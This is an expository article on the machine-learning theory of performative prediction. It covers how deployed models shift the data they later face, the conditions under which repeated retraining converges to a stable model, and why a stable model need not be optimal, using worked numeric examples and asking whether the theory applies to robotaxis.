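# Performative prediction: models that change the data they later face, and whether the theory fits robotaxis

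## How a deployed model can change its own data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they later receive. A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road makes the road busy. A bank that charges apparently risky borrowers a higher rate makes some of them more likely to default. Standard theory leaves out both effects because it treats the process that generates the data as fixed. In *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed how to include such effects with one change to the usual mathematics.

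### Training on a fixed distribution

A predictive model takes some features of a case, x, and predicts an outcome, y. For a bank's credit model, x might hold an applicant's income and number of credit lines, and y is 1 if the applicant later defaults and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a set of numbers written θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model with parameters θ is on a single case z = (x, y). With squared loss, predicting a 70% chance of default gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the applicant defaults and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the applicant repays.

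Some cases turn up more often than others, and a probability distribution D describes how often. The model's expected loss on D, which statisticians call its risk, is its average loss over cases that come from D:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D

Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes this number smallest on a sample of past cases. The resulting model works well on future cases only if they come from the same D. Often they do not, and a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

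Data can also shift for reasons unrelated to the model. A recession, for example, raises default rates at every bank, whatever software the bank uses to score applicants. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call this intrinsic drift, and call change induced by a model's own predictions performative drift. Both can occur at once, and comparing the data before and after deployment doesn't separate them. Isolating the model's share requires knowing what the data would have looked like in the same period under a different model.

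Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a model's predictions are changing its data. For part of the data stream, the operator replaces the predictions with arbitrary ones. Cases at one end of a feature's range get one label, cases at the other end get another, and the labels swap after a fixed number of cases. If a kind of case grows more common whenever it receives a particular label, and this continues through each swap, the predictions are causing the growth. The effect of an outside cause, such as a recession, would not follow the swaps. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback more reliably when the periods between swaps were longer, and tended to miss weak feedback when they were short. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no feedback, which seems high for a test with a 1% significance threshold, although Gower-Winter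 and colleagues call the result promising. The larger difficulty is that few operators of dangerous systems could issue arbitrary predictions for an hour, as the operator of a spam filter could.

### Where the word comes from

The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin (1962) used "performative utterances" for sentences that do something when they are spoken. They describe nothing and are neither true nor false. Saying "I do" at the right point in a wedding is part of getting married, and saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet.

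Sociologists of finance later borrowed the word for economic models, in a looser sense. Unlike a wedding vow, which makes a marriage by convention, a formula can alter a market only by causing people to trade differently. The standard example is the Black–Scholes equation, which gives a price for an option, the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) concludes that option pricing theory changed the world, in general in ways that made the theory more accurate. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, identifies two ways this happened: markets changed in ways that better fit the theory's assumptions, and traders used the theory in arbitrage, which means profiting from prices that are out of line with one another. The fit was never complete or permanent, as MacKenzie insists. *Counterperformativity*,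 by MacKenzie and Bamford, is about the opposite case, in which people's use of a model undermines the model's own assumptions.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A performative prediction can push its outcome towards the forecast or away from it. In the bank loan example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction is self-fulfilling. A bank's model gives an applicant an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk further. The prediction is also too low, because a model that learned from loans at ordinary rates underestimates defaults at the higher rate. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that the bank could perhaps fix this by making its predictions conditional on the interest rate. They think another effect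 is harder to fix. Applicants who know about the model may rearrange their finances to get a better score, and the correlations in the old records then no longer hold.

Traffic forecasts tend to be self-negating. If an app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and it fills. Some predictions are meant to be self-negating. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating and then spend extra resources on the pupils with low scores. If the help works, some pupils the model rated as unlikely to graduate will graduate, which makes the model look less accurate.

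A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private from public predictions for this reason in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), which shares its main title with the 2020 paper they helped write. The background to the 1954 work was a 1928 argument by Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, that economic theory and statistics alone could never yield sound economic forecasts, because any forecast with authority and reach would alter the activity it was about.

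Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that a correct public forecast can exist in principle even when forecasts change events. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecast p is published, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast. A forecast published at that point comes true, though finding it is a separate problem.

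### The distribution map and two kinds of good model

Perdomo and colleagues carried this idea over to machine learning by replacing the fixed distribution D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The map is causal, in that it describes what would happen if one deployed θ. It does not depend on time, so the same model must produce the same data whenever one deploys it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the map covers only one cause of shift, the effect of deployment, and they count this simplicity as a virtue. The basic theory therefore leaves out other causes, such as recessions and new road layouts. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

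Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters now appear twice, because the choice of model affects both the predictions and the cases. A performatively optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all the models that one could deploy. With "argmin" for the value of θ that makes an expression smallest,

θₒ = argmin PR(θ)

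A performatively stable model, θₛ, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θₛ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

The model θₛ is stable if no other model does better on the data that θₛ has produced. An operator can check this just by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether the same model comes back. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard optimality as difficult to certify because it depends on how each rival would do on the data that the rival would produce, and nobody has collected those data.

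Repeated retraining, which the papers call repeated risk minimization, turns a common industrial habit into a rule. One deploys a model θₜ, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them and deploys that:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A model is stable if retraining it under this rule leaves it unchanged. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how much the data change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if this effect is small enough, with the limit determined by the loss function.

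### A biased coin

The smallest example in the 2020 paper is a coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the bias that exists without any model, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the loss is squared error. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model (equivalent to θ = 0), tosses land heads 70% of the time when X = +1 and 30% of the time when X = −1.

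Ordinary training on those tosses gives θ = 0.20, which reproduces the 70% and the 30% exactly. Deploying the model adds a feedback term of 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so tosses with X = +1 now land heads 74% of the time and the model is out of date. Refitting gives θ = 0.24, which shifts the odds again, but by less. In general, the best fit to the data from θₜ is μ + εθₜ. With ε = 0.2, each round of retraining closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the stable value, θ = 0.25.

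| Deployed θ | Heads when X = +1 | Best fit to the new data | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.2500 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 0.24 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74.8% | 0.248 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 74.96% | 0.2496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 75% | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The limit is the stable model, and it solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X = +1, this model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and that is the actual chance while the model is in use. It is therefore a public forecast that comes true, of the kind Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon described.

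There is nevertheless a better one. Working out the expected loss gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is smallest at μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333. The performative risk there is about 0.1833, against 0.1875 for the stable model and 0.194 for the product of ordinary training. Yet the optimal model's forecasts are plainly off: it predicts 83.3% heads when X = +1, and the true frequency is 76.7%. It wins because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In this case the gain outweighs the error. An operator who retrained on the resulting data would get θ ≈ 0.267 and lose the advantage.

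The coin is also useful for seeing what a test before deployment measures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the model's risk on current data and the change in risk that deployment brings:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where φ is whatever model is in use now. A test on existing data estimates the term before the bracket and nothing else. On the original tosses, the model with θ = 0.20 has a risk of 0.21. Its performative risk is 0.194, so the test was slightly pessimistic. But suppose that ε were −0.2, so that predictions pushed outcomes away from themselves. The original tosses would look exactly the same, the model would get the same test score of 0.21, and its performative risk would be 0.226. No amount of data from before deployment could tell the two coins apart.

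### The question for robotaxis

Robotaxis, taxis that drive without a human at the wheel, raise this problem where errors can injure people. A robotaxi's driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves and when it yields, relies on predictions such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Developers train and test the policy on records of how people behaved when the data was collected. If the cars reliably yield, pedestrians may learn to step out sooner, and cyclists and drivers may learn to cut in. A later revision of the policy, such as the robotaxi company Waymo's change of driving style, would then operate among people whose habits the earlier policy helped to form. A natural reading takes θ as the driving policy and D(θ) as the traffic that the cars encounter once people have adapted to them. How well does that reading hold, given that people learn slowly, remember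 what the cars used to do and share the road with more than one company's vehicles? And if a firm gathers its safety record before people have adapted, how well does that record predict the risk afterwards?

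## When repeated retraining settles down

In the previous section's coin example, retraining settled at the stable model after a few rounds, but on some problems it never settles. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under three conditions. One limits how much the data can change when the model changes, and the other two concern the shape of the loss function.

### The three conditions

The theorem limits how much the data can change in response to the model, and it measures that change with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁). If each distribution is a heap of sand, piled higher where cases are more common, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Work here is the fraction of the sand moved times how far it travels. If a new model makes every driver go 2 km/h faster, the distributions of speeds before and after are 2 km/h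 apart. If only one driver in ten speeds up by 2 km/h, they are 0.2 km/h apart.

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. So ε limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model, and ε = 0 means that nobody reacts. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the chance of heads by 0.02 for each value of X. That moves 2% of the probability a distance of 1, from tails to heads or back, so W₁ is 0.02 and the map's sensitivity is 0.2. This is the feedback strength that the example also labelled ε.

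The conditions on the loss involve its gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), which lists how fast the loss on case z changes as one nudges each parameter. It measures how hard that case pulls on the model during training. A loss is β-jointly smooth if the pull changes gradually, both from case to case and as the parameters change:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ²:

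ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

Such a loss has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point. If γ = 0, the loss is merely convex and may have a flat bottom or no curvature at all. The squared loss (y − θ)² has β = γ = 2. The loss for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is not strongly convex by itself, but adding a quadratic penalty on large parameters makes it so.

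### The theorem and its proof

Write G(θ) for the best fit to the data that θ produces, so that one round of retraining turns θ into G(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, any two models satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

If ε < γ/β, it follows that exactly one stable model exists and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two operators, one deploying θ and the other θ′. Each retrains on its own data, and d is the distance between the resulting models, G(θ) and G(θ′). Since G(θ′) is the best fit to the second operator's data, the average gradient at G(θ′) on those data is zero. (The full proof also covers a best fit at the edge of the permitted range, where the gradient need not be zero.)

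The two operators' data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart in earth mover's distance, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement. Switching to the first operator's data therefore raises the average gradient at G(θ′) from zero to at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. But the best fit to that data is G(θ), which is a distance d from G(θ′), so by strong convexity the gradient at G(θ′) must be at least γd. Hence γd ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality above.

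When εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, supplies the rest. Successive models differ by less and less, in such a way that the sequence must approach a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged. There can't be two such models, since retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. Setting θ′ equal to the stable model θₛ gives the speed:

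‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

For the coin, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees that at most a fifth of the error remains after each round. In the previous section's table, the error does fall to a fifth of its previous value each time.

Suppose instead that γ = 1 and β = 2, which makes the limit on ε 0.5. The number of rounds that the guarantee needs to cut the error a hundredfold rises steeply near that limit:

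| Sensitivity ε | Factor εβ/γ | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 228 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | no guarantee |

An operator that retrains once a month would need 19 years to complete 228 rounds, so a system can satisfy the theorem and still not settle in any period that matters to its operator. The theorem also assumes that people finish reacting to one model before the operator collects data for the next. Slower reactions have to be modeled in the stateful setting.

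Rescaling the parameters leaves εβ/γ unchanged, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Doubling their scale halves both ε and the smoothness of the loss with respect to the data (β), and divides γ by four.

The harder problem in practice is that the operator has to infer ε, which depends on how people react to the model. For each pair of models it has deployed, the operator can divide how far the data moved by how much the model changed, and ε must be at least as large as the largest of these ratios. But the theorem needs an upper limit on ε, which no record of past deployments can provide without further assumptions, because an untried model might provoke a much stronger reaction.

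### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues begin with a case that has no stable model. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A road would behave roughly like this if everyone took it when an app predicted light traffic and avoided it when the app predicted heavy traffic. A forecast of 0 (light traffic) fills the road, so retraining gives 1. That forecast empties the road, so retraining gives 0 again, and the forecasts alternate forever.

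Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that a public forecast can be correct required a continuous reaction. Here the reaction jumps at ½, and no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The performatively optimal forecast is ½, with a squared error of ¼. The two forecasts that retraining produces each have a squared error of 1.

Any finite ε rules out such jumps. If the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters have a closed and bounded range, at least one stable model exists however large ε is. Retraining may still fail to find it, and the 2020 paper gives an example of failure for each condition dropped.

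Retraining can fail to settle when the data react too strongly to the model. In a simple example, the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, so β = γ and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.6, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.6 and 1.96, and approaches a stable value of 2.5. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing, because no stable model exists. With ε = 1.2, there is a stable model at −5, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and keeps moving away from it.

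Repeated retraining can fail to settle if the loss has too little curvature, even when people barely react to the model. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be εθ. The average loss of a model φ on the data from θ is then εβθφ, a straight line in φ. The only stable model is 0. If we deploy θ = 0.01, the line slopes slightly upwards, so its lowest point is at φ = −1. On the data from that model the line slopes downwards, so retraining gives +1, and the models then alternate between the two ends. This happens for every ε above zero, because a sloping line has its minimum at an end of the range, however gentle the slope.

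The example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink:

ℓ = C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²

When C is large, the first term pulls hard on the model while yθ is above −1 and not at all below that, so a small change in the data can switch a strong pull on or off. If the outcome is again εθ, with ε = 0.1, retraining from θ = 2 gives −5, and retraining from −5 gives 2. Retraining can cycle like this, between other values, for any positive ε and γ.

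Each of these is a single problem built to be difficult. Together they prove that the theorem needs every one of its conditions, but they don't show that retraining always fails when a condition isn't met. An operator whose problem doesn't meet the conditions therefore can't tell from the theorem or these examples whether retraining will settle down.

When people react against a forecast, retraining overshoots. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues model a route on which each extra minute in the forecast puts off enough drivers to shorten the trip by ε minutes. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes and rain adds 10. With ε = 0.5, a rainy-day forecast of 40 minutes leads to trips of 35 minutes. Retraining then gives a forecast of 35, which leads to trips of 37.5, and the next forecast of 37.5 leads to trips of 36.25. The forecasts alternate above and below about 36.7, getting closer each time.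 Their example keeps ε below 1, but if drivers overreacted, with ε = 1.2, the forecasts would run 40, 28, 42.4, 25.1, moving further each time from the stable value of about 34.5.

### Gradient steps and finite samples

Repeated retraining, as the theorem describes it, finds the exact best fit in every round and does so with the whole distribution in view. Real operators have neither luxury. A cheaper method, repeated gradient descent, takes one step downhill on the current data and then deploys the result:

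θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z from D(θₜ)

Here η is the step size. Even for very small steps, Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only for weaker reactions, with ε below γ/(β + γ). With γ = 1 and β = 2, that lowers the limit from 0.5 to about 0.33. They left open whether gradient descent needs this lower limit, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it doesn't. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ε < γ/β. At or above γ/β, no choice of step sizes works for some problems.

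The method needs little computation but many deployments. For γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.3, their step size and bound guarantee that the error falls a hundredfold after about 500 deployments, compared with ten for full retraining. These are worst-case figures, and a given problem may need far fewer. But every step requires new data from newly deployed parameters, so Kehrenberg and colleagues regard both methods as practical only where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulator.

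The operator also has only a finite random sample from D(θₜ), which can differ from the true distribution. Perdomo and colleagues handle this by requiring large samples and weaker feedback, with ε below γ/(2β). With high probability, retraining then brings the model to within a small distance δ of the stable model and keeps it nearby. It isn't guaranteed to get closer, because at that distance the sampling noise is as large as the remaining error.

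The drawback is the batch size, which in their theorem grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of values that describe each case. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and ten features plus an outcome, that expression is about 5 × 10¹⁸ cases per round, before constants. The number is this large because the proof requires the whole sample to resemble the whole distribution. Training needs only the average gradient to be about right, which is a much weaker requirement.

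### Deploying at once or waiting

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each single case. In ordinary training it makes no difference when the updated model goes into use. Here it matters, so the operator has to choose between two schedules:

- **Greedy deployment** puts the model into use after every update. The next case already reflects the new parameters.
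- **Lazy deployment** makes many updates on data from one deployed model before it releases the result. The number of cases between releases grows over time.

Both reach the stable model if ε < γ/β and the gradients are not too noisy. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, the usual rate for fixed data. Feedback replaces γ with γ − εβ in the constant, as if people's reactions had made the loss flatter. With γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.3, the effective curvature is 0.4. Because the bound depends on the square of this curvature, greedy deployment needs about six times as many cases as it would without feedback, and 2,500 times as many if ε rises to 0.49.

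Lazy deployment approximates full retraining. The data distribution stays fixed between releases, so the updates converge on the best fit to it however strong the feedback is, and a poor starting model does less lasting harm. Lazy deployment needs far fewer releases but many more cases for each one. Suppose the target squared error is 0.0001 and the number of cases between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 cases and 10,000 releases, while lazy deployment needs about a million cases and 100 releases.

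In simulations with a single number to estimate, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong, as the bounds suggest. The bounds leave out the engineering work of each release and the burden on users who must adapt to each new model, both of which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention. A robotaxi company would have little choice but to use lazy deployment, since it would have to test a driving policy before putting it on the road and could not release a new one after every trip.

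### Sensitivity to predictions, and neural networks

The strong convexity requirement excludes most modern models. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem gives no guarantee for neural networks, even when feedback is very weak. It is also odd to measure people's reactions against changes in parameters, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and no applicant or pedestrian could tell them apart.

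Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore make the data depend on the model's prediction function, f, and measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. This removes the obstacle of convexity, because squared error is strongly convex in a network's predictions even though it is not convex in the network's parameters.

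In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move. They replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which for two densities p′ and p is

χ²(p′, p) = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))² / p(z) dz

A distribution map is ε-sensitive in this new sense if the divergence between the data of two models is at most ε times the mean squared difference between their predictions. The mean squared difference depends on the cases over which one averages, and a constant C limits how much it can grow when one moves from data that some model has produced to the data from before deployment. With γ now measuring curvature in the predictions, and M the largest gradient with respect to a prediction, repeated retraining converges to a unique set of stable predictions if

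√(Cε)·M/γ < 1

The χ² divergence is infinite when one model produces cases that never occur under the other. The condition therefore allows a model to make existing kinds of cases more or less common, but not to create new ones. The earlier example in which the outcome is exactly 1 + εθ violates this condition, because any two different models produce different single values. This restriction is a real loss, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance can't simply replace the χ² divergence. They construct a problem that meets all their other conditions but in which retraining alternates between two models, however small ε is.

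The result also assumes that blending the predictions of two available models gives another available model, which is not generally true of networks of fixed size. For squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker version without that assumption. If the network can approximate the right predictions to within κ, and 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, and this neighbourhood shrinks as κ does.

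Their example of a reaction that qualifies, *resample-if-rejected*, imitates people who rewrite a rejected social-media post. The system draws a case at random and rejects it with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the model's prediction and lies between 0 and 1 − δ. It replaces a rejected case with another random draw. The factor for the clean version is (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ exceeds 0.5. The version for real networks doubles the factor, so δ must exceed about 0.67. Because δ is also the lowest possible chance of rejection, the guarantee for networks covers only systems that reject at least two-thirds of cases whatever the model predicts. In such systems, the model's own influence is small by construction. A small two-layer network did settle in their simulations at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts.

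Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another approach that doesn't require convexity, by Li and Wai, who let the data depend on the model's parameters, as in the original theory, but accept a weaker result. Their methods reach a model whose average gradient, on the data it produces, is small but perhaps not zero. Such a model might still be far from the best fit to its data.

Mofakhami and colleagues think their change does not go far enough, because people often respond to decisions or actions based on a prediction. They leave that case to future work. It is the case that matters for a robotaxi, because a pedestrian can see whether the car slows down but not its estimate of whether she will step out.

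### Tighter bounds and the use of old data

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining can't, in general, converge faster than these theorems say or under stronger feedback than they allow. On some problems that satisfy the original three conditions, the error shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)ᵗ. This is less surprising for those conditions than for networks, since the coin's error is already multiplied by exactly εβ/γ each round. The paper also improves the prediction-based theorem and proves a matching limit for the improved version. It averages the difference in predictions over the data that a deployed model produces, which removes the constant C and makes the condition √ε·M/γ < 1.

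The limits apply only to retraining on the latest data. Many operators keep their old data, and Khorsandi and colleagues show that training on some of it as well can help. In the prediction-based setting, retraining on an equal mix of the last two datasets can settle down with the factor √ε·M/γ as high as about 1.155, provided that C is close to 1. Using the older data does not change which models are stable.

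The overreacting drivers from the travel-time example illustrate the reason, although their fixed travel times fall outside the theorem. With ε = 1.2, retraining on the latest data gave forecasts of 40, 28, 42.4 and 25.1. If the operator instead averages the last two datasets, the forecasts after 40 and 28 are 35.2, 38.1, 32.0 and 33.9, and they settle towards 34.5 because averaging dampens the overshoot. Averaging slows a self-fulfilling runaway but does not stop it. When the outcome is 1 + 1.2θ, the averaged sequence from 0 and 1 continues with 1.6, 2.56 and 3.5 and keeps growing.

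Old data can speed up convergence only to a limited extent. Under the original three conditions, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem on which no weighting of past datasets reduces the error faster than (εβ/2γ)ᵗ, so old data can at best halve the factor on that problem. With a factor of 0.6, cutting the error a hundredfold would take at least about four rounds instead of ten. In their credit-scoring simulation, going from one dataset to two nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Adding more datasets helped less and less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

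## Why a stable model need not be the best one

If repeated retraining converges, it reaches a stable model, but the convergence theorems do not guarantee that this model is a good one. An operator can check whether a model is stable with data from one deployment, but checking whether it is optimal would require data from deploying alternative models, which nobody has done.

The missing data matter even in small problems. If predictions did not affect the coin from the first section and its bias were fixed at 0.25, the stable model would produce the same data as it does now, but it would be optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether those ideas would hold up elsewhere.

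### How far apart the two models can be

When people react weakly, the stable model is at least close to the best one. To show this, Perdomo and colleagues need one more constant, L_z, which limits how much the loss can change from one case to another:

|ℓ(z; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ)| ≤ L_z‖z − z′‖

(The constant β in the previous section limits changes in the gradient of the loss, while L_z limits changes in the loss itself.) If the loss is also γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, every stable model θₛ and every optimal model θₒ satisfy

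‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two models. On the data from θₛ, the best fit is θₛ, so strong convexity makes the loss of θₒ higher there by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying θₒ moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. Since θₒ has the lowest performative risk, this reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss, so L_zεd ≥ (γ/2)d², which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ. For the coin, the bound is 0.2 and the true distance is 0.083.

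The bound says much less when reactions are strong, partly because L_z has to cover the steepest change in loss for any permitted model. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the data are a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.4, this risk is −0.3θ². Retraining converges because ε is below the limit of 0.5, and each round multiplies θ by 0.8. Starting from 1, the models are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and they approach the stable model at 0. The performative risk rises from −0.3 to −0.192 to −0.123 and approaches 0, its highest possible value, so retraining converges to the worst model.

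Each refit nevertheless looks like progress because it lowers the loss on the current data. On the data from θ = 1, switching to 0.8 lowers the loss from −0.30 to −0.32, but once the data respond to the new model, the loss rises to −0.192. If θ may range from −10 to 10, L_z is 20 and the bound puts the optimum within 16 of the stable model. Every permitted model is already within 10 of it, so the bound is true but rules out none of them.

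The graph of −0.3θ² is a hill, so performative risk here is concave even though the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that this can happen below the retraining limit. It happens when the movement of the data outweighs the upward curve of the loss. On more complex problems the graph may have several valleys, and a method that moves downhill in small steps can stop in a poor one.

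### When performative risk is convex

Miller and colleagues looked for conditions that rule this out. Their main one, mixture dominance, concerns the data from a model that lies between two others. For any fixed model φ, any θ and θ′, and any α between 0 and 1, it requires

Risk(φ, D(αθ + (1 − α)θ′)) ≤ α Risk(φ, D(θ)) + (1 − α) Risk(φ, D(θ′))

This condition means that the in-between model must not produce data that are harder to predict than a blend of the data from the outer two. With this condition and the earlier ones on the loss and the map, performative risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. The hill-shaped example shows that the result fails when ε is above γ/(2β).

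For some kinds of reaction, performative risk is convex however strong the reaction is. Miller and colleagues describe a forecast of an election margin in which predicting a large lead discourages people from voting. If the margin shifts linearly with the forecast's parameters and the loss is squared error, performative risk is convex at any strength. This is a location-scale family, in which the model shifts or stretches a fixed distribution in proportion to its parameters.

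Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but the stable model can still be far from it. Suppose an outcome has mean 10 for every forecast θ, and standard deviation θ. With a loss of ½(z − θ)², the stable forecast is 10 and its performative risk is 50. The optimal forecast is 5, which is too low on average but halves the risk because it makes the outcomes less spread out. Retraining doesn't lead to this forecast, because the best forecast for any fixed set of data is the average.

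### Finding the optimum

An operator who doesn't know the distribution map could deploy slightly altered models and see which have lower losses. With p parameters, getting within Δ of the lowest performative risk this way takes on the order of p²/Δ² cases. For location families, Miller and colleagues reduce this to about p/Δ. The operator deploys randomly chosen models and uses linear regression to estimate how the data shift with the parameters. It then collects more data with all parameters at zero, adds the estimated shift for any candidate model to those data, and searches for the best candidate on a computer. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, the first method takes a million cases and the second a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

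The saving depends on having the right form for the reaction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Lin and Zrnic that when data are scarce, a somewhat wrong form can still beat a method with no assumptions, though part of the error remains however much data the operator collects. The random deployments are a separate problem for robotaxis, because nobody could responsibly put randomly chosen driving policies on public roads, whereas a lender might randomise the weights in a credit score.

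Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, instead correct the gradient. Writing p_θ(z) for the probability density of the data from θ, the slope of performative risk has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ)∇log p_θ(z)], with z from D(θ)

Repeated gradient descent uses only the first part of the gradient, the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed. The second part is the effect of the data changing as the model changes. To estimate it, Izzo and colleagues assume that the data have a known form, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ in an unknown way. They estimate the mean after each deployment and compare its changes with the changes in θ over recent deployments.

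In a version of their example, the loss is zθ and the average of z is θ + 0.5, so the performative risk is θ² + 0.5θ. Its slope has two parts, θ + 0.5 and θ. Ordinary gradient descent stops where the first part is zero, at θ = −0.5, where the risk is 0. The full slope is zero at θ = −0.25, where the risk is −0.0625. The stable model is twice as far from zero as the optimum and no better than setting θ to 0. The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so in this form it is impractical for a large neural network.

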